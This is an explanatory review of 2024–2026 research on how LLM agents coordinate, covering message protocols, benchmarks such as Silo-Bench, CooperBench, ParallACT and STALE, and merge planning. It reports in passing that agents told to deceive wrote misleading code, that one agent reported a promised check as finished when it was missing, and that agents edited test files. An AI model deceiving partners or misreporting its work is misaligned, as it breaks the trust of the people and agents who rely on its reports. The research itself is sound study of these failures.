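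A language model reading each reply might detect something odd, such as a rainy day with no precipitation, but a routine that replaces the model will do so only if its author included a check. However, the routine reads a field the same way every time, so one good test can reveal a misreading that would affect every later message.

Marro and colleagues measured the cost of communication but not how often the two agents interpreted a message differently. Negotiating the weather protocol and writing the routines for it cost 4.3 US cents, while each exchange in prose cost 2 cents, so the protocol saved money from about the third use. In a network of 100 agents, 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with prose alone.

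*Contemporary Agent Technology* (August 2025) described proposals like Agora as very early. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) sets out a similar process and adds a joint test, in which the two agents agree on test data and try their programs together. The test could reveal the disagreement over temperature if the data included a day whose high and average both agents knew.

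According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents. Yuan and colleagues point out that A2A ensures that a message is well formed, but not that two agents interpret it the same way.

### Silo-Bench: combining what other agents know

An agent may understand every message it receives and still fail to combine the messages into a correct answer. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by dividing the data for 30 algorithmic tasks equally among the agents in a team. Ten tasks, such as finding the largest number, needed one result from each agent. Another ten, such as calculating running totals, depended mainly on exchanges between neighbouring agents. The hardest ten, such as sorting a list, could require information to pass between any two agents.

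Teams had 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, which communicated through direct messages, broadcasts to everyone or shared files. All the agents in a team ran on the same one of three open models from 2025. This makes 54 configurations and, with 30 tasks each, 1,620 runs. The main measure is the share of agents that submitted the right answer:

S = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ = y*]

Here N is the number of agents, ŷᵢ is agent i's answer and y* is the right answer. The term 1[ŷᵢ = y*] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A second measure gives partial credit, for example for a list that is mostly in order.

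The average success rate was 36.9% with DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% with Qwen3-Next-80B. No method of communication was best for all three models. Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent, and report these success rates for GPT-OSS-120B:

| Team size | One result per agent: single agent / team | Neighbours: single agent / team | Any two agents: single agent / team |
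|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% / 82.0% | 90.0% / 62.0% | 80.0% / 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% / 51.3% | 73.3% / 22.0% | 60.0% / 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% / 18.0% | 30.0% / 6.0% | 26.7% / 0% |

The single agent's results also fall because the amount of data grew with team size. The size of the team's disadvantage is uncertain because the paper's overall results for GPT-OSS-120B are lower than the team figures in this comparison. For teams of two, the overall average is 34.4%, but the three figures in the table average about 62%. Using the lower figure would make the disadvantage larger.

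The agents organised their communication well. When looking for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often obtain enough information but cannot combine it, a problem they call the "communication-reasoning gap". Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% on the easiest tasks with partial credit, but only 62.0% when answers had to be fully correct. This evidence is weak because an agent can come close to the right number without having received all the data.

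The researchers used the message logs to classify about 300 runs, of which 153 succeeded. The most common fault, in 112 runs, was submitting before enough information had arrived. One agent answered after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. In 90 runs, agents submitted different answers from one another. In 86, agents had received all the data but still calculated a wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. Some runs had several of these faults. The gap that Liu and colleagues describe is therefore real, but agents more often answered too early than failed to combine a complete set of data.

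A short program would have prevented many calculation errors, such as the total that was off by one, but it would not have helped an agent that ran it on only 28 of the 100 parts of the data.

### Games between programs that read each other

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code before it chooses a move. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied how language models handle such games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round where players can't read each other's code, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point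 each.

Cooperation can be stable when each program can read the other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 points each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

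CliqueBot compares the programs' text, not their behaviour. If one copy contains an extra space, both programs defect, even though they follow the same rule. A program could instead try to work out what its opponent will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that such programs can cooperate when one might expect them to defect against each other, in a setting where each can read all of the other's code.

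Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could predict the behaviour of 239 programs that people had written for repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. One well-known program, Tit-for-Tat, would do so because it cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

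The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the programs. It scored 88.0% after the researchers removed comments and strategy names, and 84.2% after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one. The model was therefore following the programs' logic rather than relying only on descriptive names. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. This test was easier than most handoffs because the question had a yes-or-no answer and involved only one very simple opponent.

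The researchers then had agents using another model, Kimi K2, write programs for ten matches in a row. Before each new match, an agent could read its opponent's previous program. The agents usually adapted to that program, but after the first match their own programs used the opponent's code much less during play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that responded to the opponent's past moves and did not need to analyse its code.

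Agents instructed to deceive their opponents sometimes wrote code mainly to mislead them. Agents that work for the same user have less reason to do this, but an outside agent may write misleading code on purpose.

### Predicting what an unfamiliar program will do

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. They assembled 400 cases from 371 programs, mostly solutions to programming contests, and gave language models the code and its input but no way to run it. For each case, a model had to predict the final output of a shorter run and a longer run. It also had to predict the values of selected variables partway through a loop (a repeated block of code) and just after the loop ended.

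| What the model had to predict | GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% | 82.0% |
| Output of the longer run | 77.0% | 32.5% | 44.2% |
| Values during the loop | 65.5% | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| Values after the loop | 63.5% | 11.8% | 14.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning performed best of the seven settings tested. So an agent that relies on a quick reading is much more likely to be wrong than one that works through the program. A longer run may also involve larger numbers or different parts of the code, so its length may not be what makes it harder.

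The models did far worse on thirty cases that used a routine from NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The best setting answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other six settings got none right. One routine cannot represent all library code, but agents often have to use code of this kind.

Results are better on short functions. Meta's *CWM* (2025), a model trained partly on records of programs running, predicted the output of 94% of functions in a standard test, where functions are 3 to 13 lines long. *Debugging code world models* (2026) found that text made up 46% of the outputs in that test but 73% of the same model's errors. Agents that exchange programs often handle text, such as file names and commands.

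### When sending a program helps

None of these experiments compared agents given a program with agents given a prose description of the same work, so the evidence about replacing prose with code is indirect. It suggests that code reduces misreading mainly when the receiver can run it instead of having to predict what it will do. Even strong models often make wrong predictions about longer programs.

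The closest comparison of reading code with running it involves single models, not agents exchanging work. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026), Grok Code Fast 1 solved 47.7% of problems by reasoning in prose, 47.7% by working through code without running it, and 56.0% when the code was run. The last figure covers only 284 problems, while the other two cover 350, apparently because some results were unreadable. If the missing 66 count as failures, running the code solved only 45.4%. Running code therefore helps only if the program works and produces a result that the receiver can use.

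An agent can also run a program and still misunderstand its output. B could run A's export program, see 1250 and take it for euros, unless B knew that the sale was for €12.50. A's test contained both numbers, so sending B the test and its result would have revealed the unit. Code is therefore most likely to prevent misreading when the receiver can run it safely, the sender states its units and side effects, and both agents know the right answer to at least one example. A sentence saying that the amounts were in cents would also have worked, and Zeng's results suggest that a strong model would have passed it on intact.

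## Experiments with agents editing the same code at the same time

Agents that change the same program have to understand each other's messages and make edits that fit together. Two studies from 2026 tested this by giving two agents different requirements for one codebase. The agents usually work on separate copies of it, and they succeed only if the combined program meets both agents' requirements.

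### Two features, two workspaces

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library, and each has to add one feature. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The researchers showed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution for each group of features that passes all the tests. However, the separate reference solutions conflict when merged in 77% of the tasks.

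The researchers tell each agent only about its own feature. The agents can send each other messages, which appear in the recipient's next prompt, but they cannot see each other's files. When both have finished, the researchers merge the patches with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. If the merge fails, they try keeping both agents' lines wherever the patches conflict, and then ask a very small language model to resolve the conflict. They run both features' tests on the result. In the single-agent baseline, one agent adds both features.

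| Model | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of agents using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 25% of tasks, roughly half the single-agent rate. The paper's abstract puts the average loss at 30%, but by the counts behind this table, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. It was small on the hardest tasks because single agents rarely solved them either.

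A later version of the paper tested whether people lose as much when they cannot see each other's files. Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Among tasks where the agents could add each feature separately, the best models still failed about half when working in pairs, so difficulty in writing the code cannot explain those failures.

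In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added its own feature, some decline was inevitable, because more features had to work. If each feature worked 83% of the time, independently of the others, two would both work 68.6% of the time, three would all work 57% of the time, and four 47%. The measured decline is steeper than that, so extra features alone would not explain it. None of the measured success rates corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 46, so they may average several runs or cover different tasks at each team size.

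### Agreeing where to edit and what the code should do

Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks without messages between the agents, and success hardly changed. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of the tasks either way, and the average over the five models was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without.

Messages between agents reduced collisions. With only Git's ordinary merge, pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded 20.4% of the time with messages and 13.9% without. This advantage disappeared once the merging step could keep both agents' lines, so the messages had mostly prevented collisions that a simple tool could repair. Messages also took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps.

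Khatua and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing spatial coordination (agreeing where each agent will edit) from semantic coordination (agreeing what the code should do). Their main example comes from Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. Jinja can group items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option, off by default, that makes the grouping distinguish "CA" from "ca". The other had to add an option that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the first few lines of the same function.

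The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which part of lines 1161 to 1230. To avoid a collision, the second agent put both options in its patch. It then reported that the capital-letter option was on by default. The first agent had mentioned that the default should match an existing filter, which ignores capitals. Neither agent checked the value, and the task failed. One sentence stating the correct default would have been enough to prevent the failure. The shop's agents made the same kind of mistake when they exchanged several messages without mentioning the unit.

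The experiment's instructions may have contributed to this pattern. Agents were instructed to prevent all merge conflicts, specify exact file paths and line numbers, and divide each file into sections that did not overlap. The instructions included little about agreeing on names, defaults or behaviour. Khatua and colleagues report that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains, but their revisions mainly aimed to make agents coordinate earlier and avoid overlapping edits. A prompt about behaviour might have helped more.

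Patches collided in 29.4% of runs where an agent's first message contained a plan, and in 51.5% of the others. Agents that avoided collisions also mentioned more line numbers and asked fewer questions relative to the plans they shared. These are correlations, and agents may ask questions because they have already run into trouble.

### Broken promises and ignored plans

The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down, and assigned each run one main cause.

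In 42% of the runs, the cause was a failure of expectation. One agent had clearly described its work, and the other worked as if it did not exist. For example, one agent announced where it would insert a set of global filters. Its partner had said it would call the function that returns the filters, but then wrote its code as if they would not be there.

Another 32% were failures of commitment, in which an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported the work as finished, but the merged program did not contain it. The agent's partner had relied on the report and could not inspect the code.

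The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as an agent asking "Which approach would you prefer?" and never getting an answer.

With only 50 runs, each of these shares is uncertain by about 13 percentage points, so the causes could rank differently in a larger sample. The shares also depend on the researchers' judgement of what an agent had understood, and it can be hard to tell a failure of expectation from a deliberate choice. Stanford HAI quotes a run in which one agent warned its partner that adding the same section of code would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. It had evidently received the warning, but it may have misunderstood it or thought its own plan was better. The merged program kept the partner's version, which was wrong.

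Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible, though their experiment did not test this hypothesis. Developers train language models to be wary of claims they cannot check, which is sensible when a user might be misleading them, but an agent in a separate workspace has to rely on such claims. The researchers suggest that agents send evidence with their promises, such as the exact first line of a function or the edits themselves.

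### Requests from two different developers

Unlike the agents in CooperBench, those studied in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) may not know that they have a partner. Two developers each ask their own agent for a change to the same codebase, and no orchestrator sees both requests. The paper's benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 such tasks.

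In the paper's opening example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring case, and another wants the option of descending order. In Python, the original line might be `sorted(names)`. One agent changes it to `sorted(names, key=str.lower)`, and the other changes it to `sorted(names, reverse=descending)`. Each edit does what its developer asked, but both change the same line, so keeping only one loses the other feature. A programmer who knew both requests would write `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)`.

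Mediratta and colleagues call such requirements contradictory, although only the edits conflict and a single program can satisfy both. The benchmark has 85 contradictory tasks and 70 complementary ones, in which the two changes must share an interface. For example, one agent writes a lookup function and the other writes code that calls it. If the function returns a list but the calling code needs a dictionary (a set of values stored under names), the patches may merge cleanly and still not work together.

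One requirement in each task comes from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing set of programming tasks. The researchers wrote the other requirement for 27 tasks, and GPT 5.6 Sol wrote it for 128. The researchers kept a contradictory task only if the two reference solutions failed when merged and a program written to meet both requirements passed. They kept a complementary task only if each reference solution failed a joint test on its own and the two together passed it.

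The study covers seven combinations of model and agent software. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code on 85 of the 155 tasks (50 contradictory and 35 complementary). Three open models, Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, each ran on all 155 tasks in both Claude Code and Codex. The table shows joint success.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
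|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| In parallel, aware but unable to communicate | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| In parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| In parallel, with messages and each other's requirement | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
| One after the other, with one handoff | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |

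Unaware agents scored only 16% on contradictory tasks partly because of how the tasks were selected. The researchers chose tasks whose correct reference solutions could not be merged, so two agents that each wrote a solution similar to the reference were bound to fail. The 16% is therefore weak evidence of how well the agents can coordinate. The results when agents could exchange information are better evidence, as is the 57% on complementary tasks, where separate solutions could have merged if the agents had chosen the same interface.

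### Correct halves that do not fit

ParallACT has separate tests for each contradictory requirement. The researchers ran these tests on each agent's patch before merging to check whether it worked alone, so competence failures can be distinguished from integration failures.

One analysis covered every failed run of Opus 4.8, both as a single agent and in parallel. About 22 of the single agent's 24 failures (92%) were due to a lack of competence, such as putting logic in the wrong function or returning the wrong kind of value. In 58% of the contradictory failures with parallel agents, each patch passed on its own, but nearly all of these pairs conflicted when merged. In 53% of the complementary failures, the patches merged without conflict, but the agents had chosen different names, inputs or data formats.

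Part of the contrast follows from the definitions, since a single agent makes only one patch and has nothing to merge. The per-agent results for unaware agents on contradictory tasks are more informative. Agent A's patch passed its own tests in 68% of tasks, agent B's in 92%, and at least one of them in 98%. Both therefore passed in 68 + 92 − 98 = 62% of tasks, the same as the single agent's joint success rate. After merging, only 16% of tasks passed, so most pairs of patches that passed separately failed when combined.

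When agents could check their work against the tests, the single agent succeeded on 98% of contradictory tasks. The parallel agents, each with its own tests, both produced correct patches in 98% of tasks, but their joint success rate was only 38%.

In one task, two agents edited the function that Ansible, a tool for managing servers, uses to check whether a piece of text is a valid variable name. Agent A had to make the function reject accented letters and certain reserved words, and it replaced the function's body. Agent B had to add an option for names containing dots, such as "foo.bar", and built it on the old body. Each patch passed its own tests, but no merge of the two worked. When B instead started from A's finished code, it added its option to the new body and everything passed. All six open-model configurations also solved this task with one handoff, while only one solved it with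 unaware agents.

### Messages that arrive too late

Telling Opus agents that another agent existed did not significantly improve their results, and neither did giving them a shared file for messages. The most successful of four messaging arrangements reached 32% on contradictory tasks and 77% on complementary ones. On the contradictory tasks, it used 2.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. The open models improved slightly with messages, and when all six configurations are combined, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

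Opus 4.8's messages were much more useful than those in CooperBench, which were often repetitive, vague or wrong. According to Mediratta and colleagues, the agents discussed the code they both needed in 88% of conversations on contradictory tasks and 76% on complementary tasks. They agreed on something specific, such as a function's name or who would edit it, in 59% and 74% of these conversations, respectively. A language model labelled the conversations and agreed with a human reader on 90% of a sample of 30.

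The agents still did not act on the messages in time. They usually sent one before editing, but they checked for replies mainly at the beginning and end of their work. Recipients never read about a third of the messages, and they read only 21–23% before their first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished.

The two studies delivered messages differently, which limits how closely one can compare them. CooperBench inserted each message into the recipient's next prompt. In ParallACT, an agent had to run a command to see its messages, and was instructed to do so periodically, and at least before deciding on an interface and before finishing. Automatic delivery would have prevented the unread messages in ParallACT, but agents might still not have acted on them, since CooperBench agents often ignored plans already in their prompts.

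Agreement did not guarantee a working merge either. When Opus agents reached a specific agreement on contradictory tasks, 61% of runs still ended in a collision and only 19% succeeded. Sometimes both agents implemented the agreed design in the same function, and their versions collided because they used different variable names or quotation marks. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the contested code. The Opus agents often agreed on the design without making sure that only one of them wrote it, whereas the Jinja agents had agreed on where to edit but not on what the code should do.

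Giving each agent the other's requirement raised joint success to 56% and 83%, close to the single agent's results. In 85% of the contradictory conversations, the agents assigned the shared code to one of them, and collisions fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. The improvement cannot be credited to the added requirement alone, because the new prompt also stated that the patches would be merged and that both requirements had to hold afterwards. It also gave the agents a command that waits up to 90 seconds for a message, which may have reduced the timing problem.

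### When edit history makes things worse

In the sequential runs, the second agent started from the first agent's finished code. Mediratta and colleagues counted an overwrite when an agent removed at least half of the lines that the previous agent had just added. Overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of handoffs when the second agent was shown a history of the earlier edits, which the researchers had expected would help it preserve them.

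The traces suggest that agents misread the history as a failed attempt at their own task. They found that the earlier edits did not meet their requirement and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and extended it. The prompt probably made this misreading easier, because it mentioned that another agent had already worked in the repository but not that the other agent had a different requirement.

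In runs where each agent had two turns, the history also made it easier for an agent to restore its own earlier version. The share of runs in which one agent's lines were removed and then put back rose from 15% to 39%.

Overwriting usually harmed the first agent's work. That agent's requirement passed in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of runs without one. The history itself had a smaller effect on joint success. With one handoff, Opus's joint success rate fell from 54% to 50% on contradictory tasks and stayed at 77% on complementary ones. The open models' rate fell from 60% to 53% on contradictory tasks and from 71% to 69% on complementary ones.

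### How much the choice of tasks matters

Both benchmarks use tasks chosen because the changes interact, so neither measures how often agents' changes would clash in ordinary work. Agents often work on the same project at the same time. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a collection in which 79% of agents' proposed changes were open at the same time as another agent's. However, *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) suggests that few unresolved clashes remain in project history after review.

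Some of the CooperBench tasks may also be broken. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 for this reason. If those tasks cannot be solved, every success rate in the original study is too low. The relative loss from working in pairs would be about the same, because broken tasks count as failures for single agents too. On the remaining 469 tasks, *Relic*'s own two-agent system succeeded 79.1% of the time.

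Almost all the evidence comes from pairs of agents. In the two studies, only a small CooperBench test used larger groups, of three and four agents. ParallACT's warnings about hundreds of agents are based on argument rather than measurement.

### Taking turns, or giving one agent the final say

An obvious remedy is to have the agents take turns instead of working in parallel. With one handoff, Opus 4.8 came within 8 or 9 percentage points of a single agent, a difference that could be due to chance, and the open models did as well as a single agent. The handoff used about as many tokens as running the agents in parallel. Four alternating turns used considerably more tokens and did no better. The open models' success on contradictory tasks fell from 60% to 46% when agent B went first.

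Putting one agent in charge also helped. When Mediratta and colleagues gave an Opus orchestrator both requirements and made it delegate each to a separate agent, joint success was 58% on contradictory tasks and 77% on complementary ones. The open models lost more from this arrangement, averaging 46% and 59%.

A follow-up on the original benchmark is consistent with this. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) reported results with GPT-5.5 for agents that could fetch each other's work through Git. Two equal partners solved 51% of tasks and a single agent solved 56%. A team in which one agent led, shared a task list with the other and combined both patches solved 61%. On a subset of about 50 tasks, partners with access to each other's code solved 56%, while partners without it solved 27%. Most of the loss in the original experiment may therefore have come from the agents' inability to see each other's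 work. But the effect depends on the software that runs the agents. With a different agent program, partners using Git solved 42% of the subset and a single agent solved 56%. CooperBench (2026) treats differences of up to about seven points as noise.

Both remedies had side effects. In 32% of pairs, equal partners copied so much from each other that they submitted identical patches, which could lose one of the features. The team with a leader relied on combining the agents' work at the end, and in 87% of its failures the combined program was too broken for any test to run. The leader also kept working for about two minutes after the other agent had finished, so the team took longer than a single agent.

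Mediratta and colleagues argue that turn-taking and central control will not scale. In a hypothetical example, a hundred agents working one after another for ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours. An orchestrator for a large company would have to gather requests from thousands of developers before work could begin. In 15% of the contradictory runs where agents knew each other's requirements, one agent did everything, which gives up the benefit of having several.

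This objection is weaker in practice because only agents that need the same code have to take turns. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a manager that first maps which parts of a project depend on which others, then assigns only work whose prerequisites are finished. The system's designers chose this design after finding that agents missed important parts when left to split tasks freely.

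*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of up to 32 scripted agents rewrote a single file at the same time. Conflicts rose by one with each extra agent. Automatic warnings made no difference because they arrived after the edits, but a planner that decided in advance who would edit when prevented all the conflicts. Because the agents followed scripts, the experiment does not show whether a planner could predict which files real agents will need.

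Agents can also coordinate without a manager by recording which tasks they have claimed. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) found that a shared record of these claims cut the share of work that duplicated another agent's task from 78% to zero and more than tripled useful output. Sarkar also found a new problem, in which an agent keeps waiting for code that other agents repeatedly claim.

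Rules seem to work better when software enforces them, which matters because many CooperBench failures involved broken promises. Du and colleagues let teams of agents develop their own working rules, such as requiring a review before anyone changes an interface, and then gave the rules to new agents. The new agents' programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of checks without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read the rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

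Developers in human teams often handle a conflict with newer code by updating their change and rerunning the tests, but neither benchmark tested this practice. This short handoff is needed only after a conflict, so most agents could keep working in parallel. In ParallACT's parallel runs, a very small language model had to repair the conflicts and could not query either agent about what its code was meant to do.

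## Experiments on programs that work alone and fail together

A clean merge can still produce a broken program, as Mediratta and colleagues found when agents chose different names or data formats for a shared interface. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) classifies conflicts between patches by when they appear. A textual conflict stops the merge. A build conflict appears after a clean merge, when the combined program fails to compile or fails an automatic check of its code. A semantic conflict passes both the merge and the build checks and appears only in the program's behavior.

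### A price that stays at 100

In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park give an example of a semantic conflict in a program that keeps prices in a database. Agent A adds a cache, which holds copies of prices the program has already looked up. A also changes `update_price`, the existing function for changing a price, so that it deletes the cached copy. Agent B cannot see this work. It adds `bulk_update`, a function that writes many new prices straight to the database. The patches merge cleanly, and the program then runs as follows:

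| Step | Price in the database | Price in the cache | Price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Change it to 80 with `bulk_update` | 80 | 100 | – |
| Look it up again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Each patch is correct alone. B's `bulk_update` works if there is no cache, and A's cache works if every price change goes through the function that clears it. A's patch introduced the rule that any code that changes a price must also delete the cached copy. B never saw this rule, and `bulk_update` breaks it when the patches are combined.

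In the shop example, the orchestrator could have specified the missing fact, the unit, at the start. The rule about the cache depends on how A chose to write the cache. If A had made cached prices expire after a minute, the program would have returned the old price only briefly.

### Counting the failures that a combination causes

Xia, Wu and Park built a benchmark called STALE to measure such failures. They test each agent's patch alone, then merge the same two patches and test the result. Let F₁ and F₂ be the sets of tests that fail with each patch alone, and F₁₂ the set that fails with both. The interference is the number of tests in

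F₁₂ \ (F₁ ∪ F₂)

The researchers count the tests that fail when two patches are combined but pass with either patch alone. The same patches must be tested alone and combined, because an agent asked to repeat a task may write a different program. The researchers also require each patch to pass its own task's tests, which excludes failures that occur because an agent could not do the task. The count can differ from the number of defects, since one defect can make three tests fail and a defect that no test covers adds nothing to the count.

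The researchers' first results contained a lot of false interference. They had tested each patch by itself on only its own task's tests, but had tested the combined patches on both tasks' tests. If B's patch broke something that only A's tests checked, the failure first appeared after the merge, although B's patch alone had caused it. Agents also sometimes edited the test files, which could prevent the researchers from applying the official tests consistently. When the researchers discarded those edits and ran both sets of tests on every version, nearly all the interference disappeared.

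The corrected measure misses interference that shows up only in tests of a new feature. The formula counts a failure only if the test passes with each patch alone, and a test of a new feature fails when only the other patch is present, because the feature does not exist yet. In the price example, a test that calls `bulk_update` fails with A's patch alone, so it is not counted. The formula would count the error if B had also switched an existing function, such as a nightly price import, to `bulk_update`, because a test of the import could then pass with either patch alone and fail with both.

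### From one run in 834 to 97%

The simplest STALE tasks add four small helper functions to Django, a Python framework for building websites. An agent writes functions that call the helpers, while a prepared patch changes up to four of them by renaming them, adding a required argument or changing the type of value they return. If the agent's code calls `wrap1` and the patch has renamed it `bracket1`, the merged program stops with an error.

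For renames and required arguments, the number of failures equalled the number of changed helpers in every run. This exact match is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the agent has to use every helper and cannot know which ones have changed. Agents that saw the finished change first had no failures of this kind. Across all three kinds of change, a message of about 130 tokens describing the change reduced the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04.

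For more realistic tasks, the researchers used 685 changes that Django's developers had already accepted. They paired changes that edited at least one file in common and kept 417 of the 4,262 pairs. In a representative batch, they removed about 36% of pairs for textual conflicts and about 33% because the tests did not fail before the change and pass after it on a shared starting version. Agents carried out the two tasks in each pair separately. Only one of 834 runs showed interference, in a single test.

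The last set of tasks used 12 helpers that already existed in Django. One, `phone2numeric`, converts the letters in a phone number to digits. GPT-5.5 wrote a function that removed spaces and hyphens from a number and then called this helper, while a prepared patch renamed the helper `phone_to_numeric`. For this set, a run counted as interference if the agent's function passed its tests alone, merged cleanly with the patch and then failed those tests, even if they tested a new feature. Interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

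When the agent received a message describing the finished change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) succeeded. Among runs that merged cleanly, 93% succeeded, so about 12 of the 19 failures were ordinary merge conflicts. Some of these conflicts arose because the agent edited the helper itself after learning that the helper needed a new argument. Merge conflicts are less dangerous than the original failures because the merging tool reports them.

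The results from Django's history and from the constructed tasks are compatible. Developers had reviewed the historical changes and could adapt a later change to an earlier one before accepting it. In one pair, one change altered a function's inputs and the other added code that called the function, but they worked together because the new inputs did not break existing uses. The developers' own patches also passed the tests when merged. By contrast, every constructed task includes a breaking change and requires the agent to use what has changed. These tasks show that a clash is almost certain under those conditions, but not how often the conditions arise.

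The counting rule excludes tests of new features, so it may also have missed some interference in the historical pairs. A better estimate of how often interference occurs would need records of agents working in parallel before anyone reviewed or repaired their code.

### Separate scopes and ordered merges

The messages in STALE described a change that was already finished. An alternative is to plan the combination before anyone writes code. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku treats this as a scheduling problem. Each piece of work comes with a scope, which is a list of the files it will change, and a list of the interfaces it will use. The planner then takes three steps:

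1. If one piece of work changes an interface that another uses, it records that the second depends on the first.
2. It puts pieces of work that would change the same file into different batches, and tells agents to leave alone any file that belongs to another.
3. It orders the merges so that a change to an interface comes before the code that uses it.

The planner is an ordinary algorithm that makes no calls to a language model. Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, compares it with no coordination and with automatic warnings. Across nine scripted scenarios, the combined program worked in one without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with the plan. Merge conflicts totaled 13, 12 and zero, respectively. Warnings helped only when one agent worked after another.

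A test with real agents resembles the shop example. One agent replaces an invoice field called `amount`, in dollars, with `amountCents`, in whole cents, while another writes code to add up invoices. The agents edit different files, so their patches merge cleanly. Without coordination, no combined program worked with any of the three models tested, and the warnings did not help. With the plan, the combined program worked in all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, all five with GPT-5-Codex and three of five with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

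The comparison favoured the plan because it gave the second agent the exact new field and its unit, while the warning said only that a teammate might be editing something. Muku acknowledges that a detailed but late warning might also have worked, and the results from STALE suggest that such a warning could help if the agent still had time to use it.

Muku argues that agents assigned to different files could still collide if they ignored their assignments, so the experiment has to check whether they follow them. In five runs with Opus 4.8, no agent changed a file it had been told to leave alone. Five runs are too few to rule out frequent lapses, since the result is compatible with a true lapse rate of about 40%.

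The more serious limitation, which Muku also acknowledges, is that a person wrote the lists of files and interfaces. In the invoice test, that person already knew that the field would change from dollars to cents and which code depended on it. A short algorithm can do the rest once someone has that information.

### A manager with isolated workers

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, by Geng and Neubig, describes a system called CAID in which a language model does the planning instead. This manager assigns closely linked files to the same worker and gives every worker a separate copy of the project. Workers run the relevant tests before submitting a patch. If the patch conflicts with newer code, the worker who wrote it fetches the latest version, resolves the conflict and submits it again. Human programmers commonly handle conflicts this way, but CooperBench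 and ParallACT did not test the practice.

Geng and Neubig compared this arrangement with a single agent on two benchmarks. Commit0-Lite consists of 16 Python libraries with their function bodies removed, and the score is the share of tests passed. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 research papers in code. The team had four workers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench.

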